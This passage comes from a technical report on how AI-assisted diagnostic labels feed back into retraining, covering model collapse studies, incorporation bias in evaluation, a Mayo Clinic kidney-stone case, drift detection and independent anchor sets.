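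In many diseases, both channels operate together. A diagnosis of melanoma in situ leads to surgery, so with a lower diagnostic threshold, surgeons remove more harmless lesions. In the example with w at 0.8, the number of diagnoses doubles. If none of the additional lesions would have killed anyone, the death rate among diagnosed patients falls by about half, although nobody lives longer. A prognostic model trained on those records would predict a lower risk of death from the disease, and hospital staff could easily mistake the better survival figures for proof that treating milder lesions saves lives.

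## Whether recycled labels cause model collapse

A shifted threshold changes which cases receive which of two diagnoses, but both diagnoses remain in the archive. Research on generative AI, which writes text or produces images, describes a more drastic outcome called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a process in which models learn from data that earlier models generated and gradually represent the original data less accurately. The models lose information about rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

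Unlike the datasets in model collapse research, most diagnostic archives contain scans and slides from real patients, so only the labels can come from a model. A clinician also usually signs the diagnosis before it becomes a label. These differences rule out some kinds of collapse, but not all.

### How rare cases disappear

Chance alone can remove a rare diagnosis from the training data. Suppose a set of 1,000 pathology reports includes one report of a rare tumour. A model learns the frequency of every diagnosis perfectly and writes 1,000 new reports, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the new reports mentions the tumour is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example of the tumour to learn from, so no later model will write about it. If some new reports do mention the tumour, it can still be lost in a later generation.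 It disappears by the fifth generation in about 73% of such chains and by the tenth in about 84%.

Averaged over many chains, the tumour's frequency stays at one in 1,000, because the tumour becomes more common in the few chains where it survives. The process is therefore not biased against it. Rare cases disappear because their frequency starts close to zero and can't recover once it reaches zero. Shumailov and colleagues prove that such a chain eventually produces a single kind of output, even if every model fits its data perfectly. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), a statistical analysis of the same process, finds that with unlimited samples the models would recover the original distribution.

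Real models add errors of their own. A model may be too simple to represent the data or poorly fitted to them. Beam search, which many text generators use, adds another error. It looks for the most probable sequence of words instead of drawing sequences at random in proportion to their probability. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that even a perfect model would then produce too many common phrases. Unlike chance, this bias works against rare cases in every generation.

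Shumailov and colleagues tested a chain of small language models on Wikipedia text. Each model learned from its predecessor's output, which was generated with beam search. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, performance deteriorated only slightly.

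### Replacing the original data or adding to it

Many collapse experiments delete all earlier data after each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. They trained small language models on children's stories, and other models on the shapes of drug molecules and on photographs of faces. Error rose in all three cases when each generation's output replaced the earlier data. When the output was added instead, the language models' error stayed level or fell, and the molecule model's error stayed roughly constant.

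Even with the original data, the face generator still got worse, though much more slowly. It preserved major differences such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses, so keeping the original data doesn't necessarily protect every uncommon feature. Language models trained on equally large but wholly synthetic datasets also deteriorated, though more slowly than with small datasets, so the benefit of keeping the original data didn't come simply from having more data.

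Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove a result for linear regression, and their proof happens to describe recycled labels. The inputs are the same in every generation. Each model predicts labels for them, random noise is added to the predictions, and the next model learns from the result. With d input variables, T cases per generation and noise of variance σ², the expected error after n generations is

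- σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n if new labels replace the old ones
- σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if they accumulate.

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the chain runs. The i-th batch makes up 1/i of the data when it is added, so its noise moves the model 1/i as much as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

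This limit exists only because the noise averages to zero. If every generation's labels err in the same direction, the shifts add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, a sum that has no limit. In the threshold example with w at 1, if developers keep all the old labels and the adjustments vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold's typical deviation always stays below 0.13. A constant adjustment keeps moving the threshold for as long as the chain runs, although keeping the old labels slows the movement.

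Researchers have since disagreed about what counts as collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, the error of a face generator had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions rely on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of earlier data, but that the threat to rare cases is real. Two of them had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their verdict is not neutral. They also have large commercial language models in mind, whose developers keep adding data, whereas a hospital that retrains on a sliding window of recent cases deletes its old data.

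Shumailov and colleagues proved that if a model repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, the curve narrows to a point and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this distance grows because the curve's mean wanders at random, not because rare cases are lost. Some of what researchers call collapse is therefore a form of drift, much like the threshold's drift when readers deferred completely and the developers' adjustments were random.

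A more practical question for a hospital is how likely a particular rare group is to become too rare. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the probability that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a set fraction of its original level within a limited number of generations, allowing for later recovery.

### When only the labels are recycled

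If a laboratory's model labels every case of a rare tumour as a common one, the rare diagnosis disappears from the labels. A pathologist can in principle restore it by re-reading the slides, provided the laboratory has kept them and someone suspects that they need another look. This kind of correction is impossible in a chain of text generators that deletes its original data, because there is nothing left to re-read.

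Labels can disappear much faster than chance alone would remove them. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. If the training labels include twice as many nurses as doctors, a model that always gives the most probable answer will label every woman a nurse. The next model then learns from labels with an even higher proportion of nurses. A model that chose "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would, on average, preserve the original proportions.

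If two tumours look the same on a slide and one is twice as common, the more common one is the better guess for each patient, other things being equal. A laboratory could not choose between them at random instead. But when it guesses the more common tumour thousands of times, the rarer one disappears from the labels, which makes them a poor training set.

Clinicians can keep a rare label from disappearing altogether. Suppose a subtype accounts for 1% of cases, no model in the chain names it, and clinicians who would recognise it unaided accept the model's answer in 80% of those cases. The archive then records the subtype in 0.2% of cases. That share doesn't fall further as long as clinicians can still recognise the subtype. But a training set of 1,000 cases would contain only about two examples, too few for most models to learn from. Clinicians who rarely see the diagnosis in the records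 may also stop considering it, and the share would then fall again.

### A limit on how far a bias can grow

Taori and Hashimoto calculate how far a bias in the labels can grow when people keep labelling some of the new cases. In each round, people label m new cases and the current model labels k others, all with real inputs. The next model trains on these cases and all the earlier data, including the original human labels.

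The bias could be the share of cases that receive a particular diagnosis. Suppose that training never changes this share by more than δ, so if 10% of the training labels are melanoma, the model calls between 10% − δ and 10% + δ of similar cases melanoma. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the share in the model's predictions then never moves further from the original human share than

(m + k)/m × δ.

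If people label half of the new cases, the limit is 2δ. If they label a fifth, it is 5δ.

The same arithmetic applies to the moving threshold. With an adoption weight of 0.8 and a constant adjustment of 0.1, the model's own threshold settles at 1.0, compared with the readers' standard of 1.5. This gap of 0.5 is five times the adjustment. The bound therefore applies equally to a rare diagnosis that is disappearing and a common one that is spreading.

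It depends on several conditions:

- People must continue to add labels. If m is zero, the formula gives no finite limit.
- Those people must keep to their original standard and label a representative sample of cases.
- The mix of patients and images must stay the same.
- The error δ must hold for any labels the data might acquire, and it must not grow as the dataset grows.

Registry coding violates the second condition because human coders get mostly the difficult reports and see the model's predictions for those reports. A hospital whose pathologists all use the model may have no unassisted labels to count towards m.

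Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. They started with 50,000 labelled pictures and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs grew by 0.8 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it labelled half of them, that share grew by 0.3 points and accuracy rose by 2.4.

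Accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold, which more than made up for the errors in the new labels. The growth in bias was tiny, but it shows that a model can become more accurate while its predictions become more biased towards the most common label. A laboratory that retrained on ten times as many slides could similarly produce a model that is more accurate overall but predicts a rare subtype less often.

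The bias grew much more on a harder task. The imSitu dataset contains photographs of people doing activities such as cooking or jumping, and the model has to identify both the activity and the people. In activities where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% if the model labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% if it labelled half. The extra human labels made little difference because the model's initial error was so large. The theoretical limit soon exceeded 100%, so it was uninformative.

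In activities where most people were male, the share of "female" predictions fell below 10%. The loop therefore favoured whichever label was already more common. The same mechanism would produce more results labelled normal in a screening programme, where most patients are healthy, and more diagnoses of cancer in a referral clinic where most biopsies are malignant.

How the model generated its output also mattered. When Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on a language model, the average number of quotation marks in a sentence completion, their measure of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling. Training the model for five times as long, until it nearly memorised its data, reduced the final beam search figure to 0.8. Adam and colleagues found the opposite in their hospital simulations, where measures against memorising reduced the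 damage. A model that memorises its labels reproduces their proportions, which limits the growth of bias, but it also reproduces every false label. Whether a hospital should try to prevent memorising therefore probably depends on whether growing bias or false labels are its main problem.

### Real chest X-rays with recycled reports

The experiment closest to a diagnostic loop is by He and colleagues, who trained a series of models on real chest X-rays, with each model learning from the reports its predecessor generated. They started every generation from the same pretrained model, so any deterioration had to come from the reports rather than from prolonged training.

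Real images were not enough to prevent collapse in these models. Over four generations, the number of different words in their reports fell from 8,186 to 94, and the share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. The average length stayed at about 68 words, so a reader who saw one report at a time might not have noticed anything wrong.

He and colleagues also measured false reassurance, meaning reports that stated "no acute findings" although the image showed a serious abnormality. The rate rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. This measure excludes reports that failed to mention an abnormality but didn't state "no acute findings".

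Several other figures, like those for collapsed lungs, are less reliable because the preprint contradicts itself. It gives the initial share of normal reports as both 40% and 60%, and the fall in an overall safety score as both 55% and 70%. It describes fluid around the lungs as almost never detected by the end, but also as mentioned in reports at a stable rate. The loss of variety and the rise in false reassurance don't depend on any of these numbers.

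Real images did not prevent the collapse because a model learns to use an image only if the training reports vary with it. Most chest X-ray reports share many sentences. Once a model starts to write those sentences for abnormal images too, the next model trains on these reports and is less likely to learn to detect the abnormalities. Eventually, the models generate nearly the same report for almost every image.

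The experimental design probably sped up the deterioration. The models generated text with beam search, which was the less stable method in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. To decide which version of each model to keep, He and colleagues measured how closely its wording matched reference reports, which favors stock phrases. A model that chose from a fixed list of diagnoses might deteriorate more slowly, but it could still lose rare labels, as the example of doctors and nurses shows.

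### Text, synthetic images and physicians' edits

He and colleagues found similar losses in text alone. They trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, on 216,307 radiology reports and then on its own output. By the fourth generation, its vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and no report in the sample they examined mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture.

The vocabulary of a larger and newer model, Qwen3-8B, grew instead. After training on notes from 1,000 glaucoma patients, it went from 11,195 words to 37,456 over the generations. But many of the added words were irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A hospital that monitored only vocabulary size would have concluded that the notes were becoming richer.

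In another experiment, a model generated chest X-rays, and its successors were trained only on generated ones. The share of X-rays that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%, and signs of pneumonia became less common. The lack of real training images makes this the medical case closest to the original definition of model collapse. It could happen in practice if developers shared synthetic scans to protect patients' privacy and others trained new generators on them.

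Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries written by four generations of a model, 25 from each, until they considered them fit for use. They changed 57% of the first generation's text, even though that generation had learned from real summaries. They changed 65% of the second generation's text and an average of 88% of the text from the last two. He and colleagues conclude that the output became clinically useless, and warn that fluent text could get past doctors who are short of time. These physicians noticed the problem, but they were editing carefully for research, so the experiment did not test what a hurried doctor would miss.

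More importantly, the physicians kept about 59% of the first generation's content, but none of their edits went back into training. In a hospital, the edited summaries would have entered the archive, and the next model would have learned from both the earlier model's text and the physicians' corrections. The main experiments discarded all human text after the first generation, so they show what happens without human correction. He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in practice.

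### Mixing in real data and filtering the rest

He and colleagues tested three remedies, using GPT-2 and radiology reports. In the first, each generation's training set contained a fixed share of real reports, freshly drawn from the original collection. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The model trained on real reports alone had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real text. After four generations, the results were:

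| Real reports in each training set | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|
| None | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.19 |
| 50% | 6.81 |
| 75% | 6.21 |

Raising the share of real data from zero to 25% brought most of the improvement, much as 10% of the original text had been enough to prevent serious deterioration in the Wikipedia experiment. He and colleagues still recommend at least 50% to 75% real data, because other measures improved less. With 25% real reports, the model's output still contained only 43 different words, so a small share of real data can preserve how well a model handles ordinary reports without preserving the variety of what it writes. For synthetic X-rays, using 25% real images did not reduce the distortion in patients' ages, and using 75% reduced it by only about 26%.

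Generating more synthetic data did not help. Perplexity rose to 346.6 when the number of synthetic reports increased to 25,000 by the fourth generation instead of staying at 5,000. This is consistent with the accumulation experiments, where the benefit depended on keeping the original data.

For the third remedy, the team used a separate language model to measure how closely each synthetic report resembled real ones, and kept the closest 75%. They favored unusual reports when choosing the real quarter of the training set. Vocabulary rose from 43 words to 93, but perplexity on real text barely changed, at 8.09. For synthetic X-rays, a similar filter with 25% real images gave almost the same image quality as 50% real images without a filter. Since filtering affected which real and synthetic cases were chosen, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from removing poor synthetic ones.

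The text filter would be a weak safeguard for diagnostic labels because it checks whether a report looks realistic without comparing it to the X-ray. It would probably keep a realistic sentence like "No acute findings" even if the patient had pneumonia. He and colleagues did not test any of the three remedies in the experiment with real X-rays and recycled reports, where this weakness would matter most.

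### The prediction of interpretative drift

*Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) extends these findings to hospital records as a whole. Shih predicts "interpretative drift", in which models trained on AI-written records still write fluently but describe rare or complex diseases as something common and harmless, even though the diseases are as frequent as before. In Shih's example, a model reads a cancer patient's PET scan, which shows how actively tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. The model correctly reports a high uptake value of 12.4 but describes a growing tumour as normal activity.

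Shih calls this scenario speculative and says nobody has yet observed it at scale. The article contains no new data and relies heavily on the preprint by He and colleagues, so it doesn't provide independent support for their findings. The danger it describes is plausible, because an error in the interpretation is harder to spot when the measurement beside it is correct.

The prediction is less convincing about which way models will drift and whether collapse is inevitable. Shih expects models to drift towards "healthy" or "normal", but Taori and Hashimoto's results suggest that they drift towards whatever is most common in their training data. A developer who prefers false alarms to missed cases can also set a threshold that makes the model report disease more often. Shih describes collapse as the inevitable result of training on synthetic data, but the accumulation experiments contradict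 this. The proposed safeguards, such as marking AI-assisted entries and keeping a separate store of human-written records, could still be worthwhile for other reasons.

### Collapse or a shifted threshold

Collapse and a shifted threshold can both make a disease disappear from the records. A threshold that keeps rising excludes mild cases first, then moderate ones, and the most severe last, because the model still ranks patients by severity. The chest X-ray experiment's result was much closer to collapse than to a shifted threshold. The reports had almost stopped varying from one image to the next, so severity no longer made much difference to what the model wrote.

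By this measure, the loops in medical practice differ considerably:

| What later models learn from | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| AI-drafted reports that doctors sign with few changes | Collapse, if developers discard older human-written reports |
| Synthetic scans from earlier models | Collapse, unless enough real scans remain |
| Real pathology reports with registry codes that nobody reviewed | Loss of rare codes, which people can restore from the reports |
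| Real slides with assisted diagnoses of borderline lesions | Shifted threshold |
| Real scans with corrected tumour outlines | Shifted boundary between tumour and normal tissue |

Full collapse is unlikely when a pathologist reads every slide and sometimes overrules the model, because her corrections keep the labels tied to what is on the slide. But the threshold for assigning the rarer label can still fall if she always accepts the model's label on the same kind of borderline mole. The rarer label then becomes more common, so a developer who checked only for disappearing categories would find a more balanced dataset and no sign of collapse.

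## Judging a model by labels it helped to write

To check whether a model's threshold has shifted, a developer might compare its answers with the diagnoses in the archive. Most evaluations of diagnostic AI work this way, using the archived diagnosis as the reference standard for sensitivity and specificity. But if clinicians made those diagnoses with the model's help, the developer is partly comparing the model with itself.

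Researchers who study diagnostic tests call the resulting error "incorporation bias". A test appears more accurate than it is because its result helped to set the reference standard. The problem is much older than AI. Suppose a panel of cardiologists decides which patients have heart failure by reading their complete files, which include the result of the new blood test under study. If that result sways the panel, the test will agree with the final diagnosis more often than it otherwise would.

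Some methodologists use the term "incorporation bias" only when the test is formally part of the reference standard, and call it "review bias" when the person making the final diagnosis has only seen the test result. AI-assisted labels can involve either. Registry software that enters a code by itself is an example of the first, and a pathologist who looks at a model's overlay before deciding is an example of the second. Trial organisers can hide the test result from the panel making the final diagnosis, but a hospital can't hide it from clinicians making routine diagnoses, because it bought the model to influence those diagnoses.

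### A thousand patients

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and that a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The model detects the disease in 90 of the diseased patients, misses it in 10, and raises false alarms for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The readers would diagnose everyone correctly on their own, but they adopt half of the model's errors. They record 5 diseased patients as healthy and 45 healthy patients as diseased, so the archive contains 100 − 5 + 45 = 140 diagnoses of the disease.

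The developer now scores the same model against this archive. The model flagged 180 patients, and the archive lists 135 of them as diseased: 90 who are ill and 45 false alarms that the readers accepted. The model therefore flagged 135 of the 140 patients recorded as diseased, for an apparent sensitivity of 96.4%. It cleared 815 of the 860 patients recorded as healthy, for an apparent specificity of 94.8%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, appears to be 135/180, or 75%, but it is actually 50% because only 90 of the 180 are ill.

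If a model's positive predictive value is p and readers accept a fraction a of its false alarms, its apparent value is p + a(1 − p). The rarer the disease, the lower p is and the more the apparent value can exceed it. In a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease, the same model's positive predictive value is 8% but appears to be 54%, which would falsely reassure a hospital worried about false alarms.

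Readers also make errors unrelated to the model, and these lower its score because a correct answer from the model then counts as a mistake. In the Chinese retinopathy programme, for example, errors in the graders' unassisted labels had made the model look less sensitive than it was. An archive can therefore understate a model's accuracy before a hospital starts using it and overstate it afterwards. The hospital would then see the model's measured accuracy improve even if the model and the patients had stayed the same.

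### How a better model can score worse

Now suppose that a developer builds a successor with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, so that it makes half as many errors, and that its errors are unrelated to the old model's. These are the average results:

| Measure | Old model, in truth | Old model, on the archive | Successor, in truth | Successor, on the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 96.4% | 95% | 66.1% |
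| Specificity | 90% | 94.8% | 95% | 94.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 75% | 67.9% | 66.1% |
| Patients classified correctly | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |

The successor looks worse on every measure. Its apparent sensitivity is low because it correctly clears nearly all of the 45 healthy patients whom the archive lists as diseased, and each of those answers counts as a missed case. A developer who saw only the two archive columns would keep the old model.

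A perfect model would agree with the archive on 95% of patients, the same as the old model. The perfect model disagrees with the archive wherever readers adopted one of the old model's errors, and the old model disagrees wherever they overruled one. If readers adopt more than half of these errors, the old model scores higher than the perfect one. That level of adoption is plausible, since physicians in the Swedish ECG study left 40% of false readings uncorrected, and the inexperienced mammogram readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues probably adopted errors even more often.

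A successor trained on the archive may avoid this penalty by learning the old model's errors. A developer who trains several candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one favours whichever has learned those errors best.

Checking the cases where the old model and the archive disagree doesn't help either. In the example, the label is right in all 50 of these cases, because they are the model's errors that readers overruled. All 50 wrong labels are among the 950 cases where model and archive agree. Wang and colleagues recommend having ophthalmologists re-read about 5% of the images on which label and model disagree, as routine quality control. This is sensible when graders haven't seen the model's output, as in their study, but with assisted labels it would miss the errors that came from the model.

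The cases where the successor's answer differs from the archived label are a better guide. There would be about 95 such patients, and the label would be wrong for half of them. The developer would need someone to re-read these cases without seeing the label or the successor's answer, and the method works only to the extent that the successor's errors are unrelated to the old model's.

### Kidney stones at Mayo Clinic

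The Metals Laboratory at Mayo Clinic in the United States has encountered this problem in routine use. It analyses more than 90,000 kidney stones a year, according to Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *New AI-augmented test refines kidney stone analysis*. Technologists grind each stone to powder and measure how much infrared light it absorbs at different wavelengths, a method called Fourier transform infrared spectroscopy. Each constituent absorbs light in its own pattern, so a technologist can estimate the stone's constituents and their proportions from the resulting curve, or spectrum.

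The result of a kidney stone analysis can determine the treatment. Patients with uric acid stones may need less acidic urine, and patients with struvite stones may need more acidic urine, so confusing the two could make a patient's condition worse. *Artificial Intelligence for Kidney Stone Spectra Analysis* (Day, Erdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes the infrared method as the reference method for stones, but it depends on a technologist to read the spectrum. Software helps by searching a library of known spectra, and a second technologist has to confirm the result before the laboratory releases it.

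The laboratory had analysed more than a million stones in this way, which gave it an archive of spectra with unassisted labels. The team trained models on spectra from this archive and on an internal library of more than 300 stone compositions. In a test on 16,491 randomly chosen spectra, covering 708 types of stone, the models agreed with the technologists on 95.2%. Under the laboratory's rules, two readings agree if they list the same constituents and the share of each differs by no more than 20 percentage points.

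#### The year of review

From October 2020 to October 2021, the models checked the laboratory's results after technologists had reported them. Twice a week, the software listed the stones for which its result differed from the report, and a qualified technologist reviewed them. Over the year, the software analysed 81,517 spectra, and its results matched the technologists' on 90.0%. Reviewers found 62 errors in the laboratory's reports among the 8,129 disagreements and upheld the original report in more than 99% of them, so they were clearly not deferring to the software.

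The laboratory corrected 78 reports that year. Besides the 62 errors found through the software, staff noticed 12 and physicians' queries brought up 4. A single mistake in releasing results caused 9 of the 12. In the previous year the laboratory had corrected 10 reports out of 82,294, so the rate rose almost eightfold. It rose because the laboratory found more of its errors, not because it made more. Isha and Shah (2023) point out in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Analyzing Kidney Stone Composition*, an editorial on the study, that the 78 corrections amount to only 0.096% of the stones.

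Mayo Clinic Laboratories attributes the increase to typographical errors that the software caught. These corrections are convincing because a typing error is wrong at any threshold and anyone who re-reads the spectrum can confirm it. The review was less informative about errors that the technologists and the models shared, because nobody re-read the 73,388 spectra on which they agreed.

The results for calcium oxalate dihydrate suggest a real difference between the models' and the technologists' thresholds for reporting it. The models reported it in 35,848 stones and the technologists in 31,667. The models may have picked up traces that the technologists overlooked, or they may have reported it too readily. Day and colleagues counted the technologists' reports as correct, which gave the models a specificity of 89.6% for this constituent.

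If the technologists had seen the models' answers first and accepted half of the 5,185 findings that only the models had made, the measured specificity would have been 94.5% for the same models and stones. The archive would also have listed dihydrate in 8% more stones. The technologists actually reported first, so the year's figures are largely free of incorporation bias.

#### Automatic release

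The laboratory then started using the models in its daily work. *AI-Augmented Kidney Stone Composition Analysis with Auto-Release Improves Quality, Efficiency, Cost-Effectiveness* (Day, Rokke and colleagues, 2024) compares the first six months of use with the same months of the previous year. The laboratory analysed 44,830 stones, 92% of which were eligible for AI-assisted interpretation. The system released 45% of the eligible results, about 18,600 stones, without a second human review. Efficiency improved by 20%, and the number of incorrect results apparently fell by 40%.

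That last figure is an apparent reduction, because a laboratory can count only the errors that someone finds. Adding a check had increased the count almost eightfold during the year of review, so removing a human check from two-fifths of the stones could have lowered it even if the true number of errors had stayed the same. The reduction may well be real, since the software was good at catching slips, but the count alone can't establish that.

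For the automatically released stones, the recorded result and the system's answer agree by design. During the year of review, the models and technologists disagreed on 408 (1.3%) of the 32,273 stones that met the criteria for automatic release at the time. Automatic release therefore probably adds few wrong labels, but it makes them harder to find because no second reader checks the result.

#### The loop found at retraining

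In 2026, Patrick Day and six colleagues reported in the journal *Clinical Chemistry* that they had found a label feedback loop when retraining an AI system in clinical use. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad summarise the finding in their 2026 review of AI in clinical chemistry, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*. The model had influenced human classifications, which entered the retraining dataset and then affected how well the updated model appeared to perform. The review doesn't name the system, but it is very probably the one from the 2023 kidney stone study, because six of the seven researchers also worked on that study.

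Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad don't say how large the effect was or whether it made the updated model look better or worse. The updated model would look better than it was if it reproduced the earlier model's answers, and worse if it corrected them. They conclude that laboratories may need independent datasets reviewed by people to evaluate later versions objectively.

The same system had therefore improved the laboratory's labels but made them less useful as a test. A model's help can make a label more likely to be correct and still leave it unsuitable for judging that model, because nobody can tell how much of the agreement is due to the model's influence. In 2023, the team noted that some labels it had assumed to be true were wrong, and planned to use the review's findings to correct the training data. Later models would then learn from better labels, but the team could correct only the errors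 that its existing models had revealed.

### Why routine checks miss the loop

Hospitals usually evaluate a model more than once. They track how often clinicians overrule it, recalculate its accuracy as new cases arrive and may run drift detectors, which are programs that look for changes in the data. Most of these checks rely on labels that the model has influenced.

The override rate can fall because the model has improved or because clinicians defer to it more often. The AUC, the common measure of how well a model ranks cases, has the same weakness. For a model that answers only yes or no, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. On the archive of 1,000 patients, the old model's AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.96, while the better successor's falls from 0.95 to 0.80. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, the AUC could stay stable while false positives increased, even when it was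 measured on unaltered labels.

Drift detectors seem better suited to the problem. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. The paper distinguishes changes in the model's inputs (covariate drift), in the frequency of each label (target drift) and in the relationship between inputs and labels (concept drift).

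Covariate drift detectors work well when the cause is a change in the images or the patients. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a software update to mammography equipment that altered the images and tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI model recalled women for further tests. A program that compared the brightness of old and new images could have detected the update. But when pathologists start to call the same kind of mole by a different name, the slides look the same, so this type of detector can't detect the change.

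Target drift detectors compare how often each label occurs, so they can sometimes pick up the loop. In the example of 1,000 patients, the share recorded as diseased rises from 10% to 14%, which is large enough to notice. It is less likely to stand out in two common situations:

- **False alarms and misses cancel out.** If 500 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, the model makes 50 errors of each kind and readers adopt 25 of each. The archive still lists exactly 500 diseased patients, although 50 labels are wrong.
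- **The change is gradual.** In the earlier example of a moving threshold, with an adoption weight of 0.8, the share of cases called diseased rises from 6.7% to 10.9% over five generations, but never by more than about 1.1 percentage points at a time. With 1,000 cases per generation, chance alone often produces differences of that size.

A detector would probably catch the gradual change if it compared the fifth generation with the original unassisted labels, but probably not if it compared each generation only with the one before. Developers who reset the baseline whenever they retrain are making the weaker comparison. Even when a detector gives a warning, it doesn't identify the cause, because a higher rate of diagnosis could come from an ageing population, a new referral policy or a model that finds disease earlier.

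Concept drift describes the loop best, because the same image now receives a different label. Rotalinti and colleagues count unintended departures from the true diagnosis as concept drift, such as those caused by inconsistent labelling. They list accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and similar scores for detecting it, and caution that other kinds of drift can change these scores too. The greater difficulty here is that the scores depend on the new labels, so accuracy seems to rise if readers adopt the model's errors. Developers usually set an alarm for falling accuracy, which would not detect this. An alarm for unexplained improvement would be easy to add, but someone would still have to find out whether the improvement was real.

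The same checks can fail in the opposite way for models that predict outcomes, because successful treatment makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. A hospital's checks could therefore flag a model that is working well and miss one whose errors its clinicians have adopted.

### Experiments in which training and test labels share errors

Some evidence that shared errors mislead developers comes from outside medicine. *The Achilles' Heel of AI* (Cook and Klawa, 2025), which discusses models for defence and disaster response, reports experiments in which systematic labelling errors in both the training and validation data produced misleading evaluations. The errors have to be systematic because a model can learn a consistent mistake from the training data and then score higher for repeating it when the test labels contain the same mistake. A model can't predict random errors in the test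 labels, so they lower every model's score.

Cook and Klawa also summarise a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, who found that on average more than 3% of the test labels in widely used benchmarks were wrong. Larger models often appeared more accurate than smaller ones because they had learned to reproduce systematic flaws in the labels. If a hospital replaces its model with a larger one, a higher score is therefore not enough to show that the new model reads images better, since it may only be better at reproducing the systematic errors of the old model and its users.

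Generated text can mislead in the same way. The blog article *Training Data Self-Poisoning* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes medical research in which models retrained on AI-written notes seemed to improve when tested on AI-written notes, but their perplexity on authentic notes was 45 times worse. The figure is second-hand, but He and colleagues measured an increase of similar size on real radiology reports.

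Simulations can expose the problem before launch because the researcher knows every true answer. After running mortality simulations, Vaid and colleagues advised developers to simulate a model's updating strategy at each site where they plan to use it, according to I.M. Matters (2023). Such a simulation could show how far the model's score on recorded labels might differ from its true score. The result would depend on how often developers assume clinicians will follow the model, and hospitals seldom know the real rate in advance.

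### Other projects with the same weakness

Few reports from clinical practice describe the problem as directly as Mayo Clinic's, whose title calls it an "unforeseen challenge". One likely reason is that laboratories that test their models only on assisted labels tend to get good results, so they have no cause to investigate. Several other projects have the conditions for incorporation bias, but they don't show how much it affected their results.

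In the bone marrow project, Mori and colleagues corrected the labels and retrained the model for five rounds before the process converged, with only several minutes of expert review in each round. By then the experts and the model rarely disagreed, so accuracy measured on the revised labels would be high even if both made the same mistakes.

*A method for rapid machine learning development for data mining with doctor-in-the-loop* describes a similar project that avoided this. Doctors also labelled cases that a model had selected, in repeated rounds, but the test set was separate, stayed the same throughout, and was never shown to them. Two medical experts had labelled it independently, with a third to settle any disagreement.

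According to Requa and colleagues, exports from PathologyWatch's skin pathology system record whether the data for each slide came from a dermatopathologist or from the AI. A developer could use that field to keep labels set by the AI alone out of a test set, but couldn't use it to identify labels from dermatopathologists who had opened the AI's overlay before making their diagnosis.

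## Which reference standards could anchor the chain

A hospital can tell that a threshold has moved only by comparing it with something that stayed still. An anchor set serves this purpose. It consists of cases with labels that no model in the chain has influenced, and the hospital keeps them out of training and uses them to judge every generation. A useful set has to meet five requirements:

- No model in the chain has influenced the labels or the choice of cases. If a model picked the slides, the set will contain few of the lesions it overlooks, however well people label them.
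- The cases are current, because patients, scanners and definitions of disease change.
- Many cases are borderline, because obvious tumours reveal little about a threshold.
- Readers see no AI output, no archived diagnosis and none of each other's answers.
- Developers never use the set for training or tuning, which includes choosing a cutoff, picking the best of several models and deciding when to stop training.

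Some of these requirements conflict. Old cases are the most certain to be free of AI influence but the least current, and a set full of borderline cases doesn't represent a hospital's ordinary patients.

### How many cases it takes

In the example of a moving threshold, with an adoption weight of 0.5, the share of cases called diseased rises from 6.7% to 8.1%. Suppose a hospital tries to detect that rise by comparing a sample of cases from before the model with a separate sample from afterwards. The usual formula for the size of each sample is

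n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

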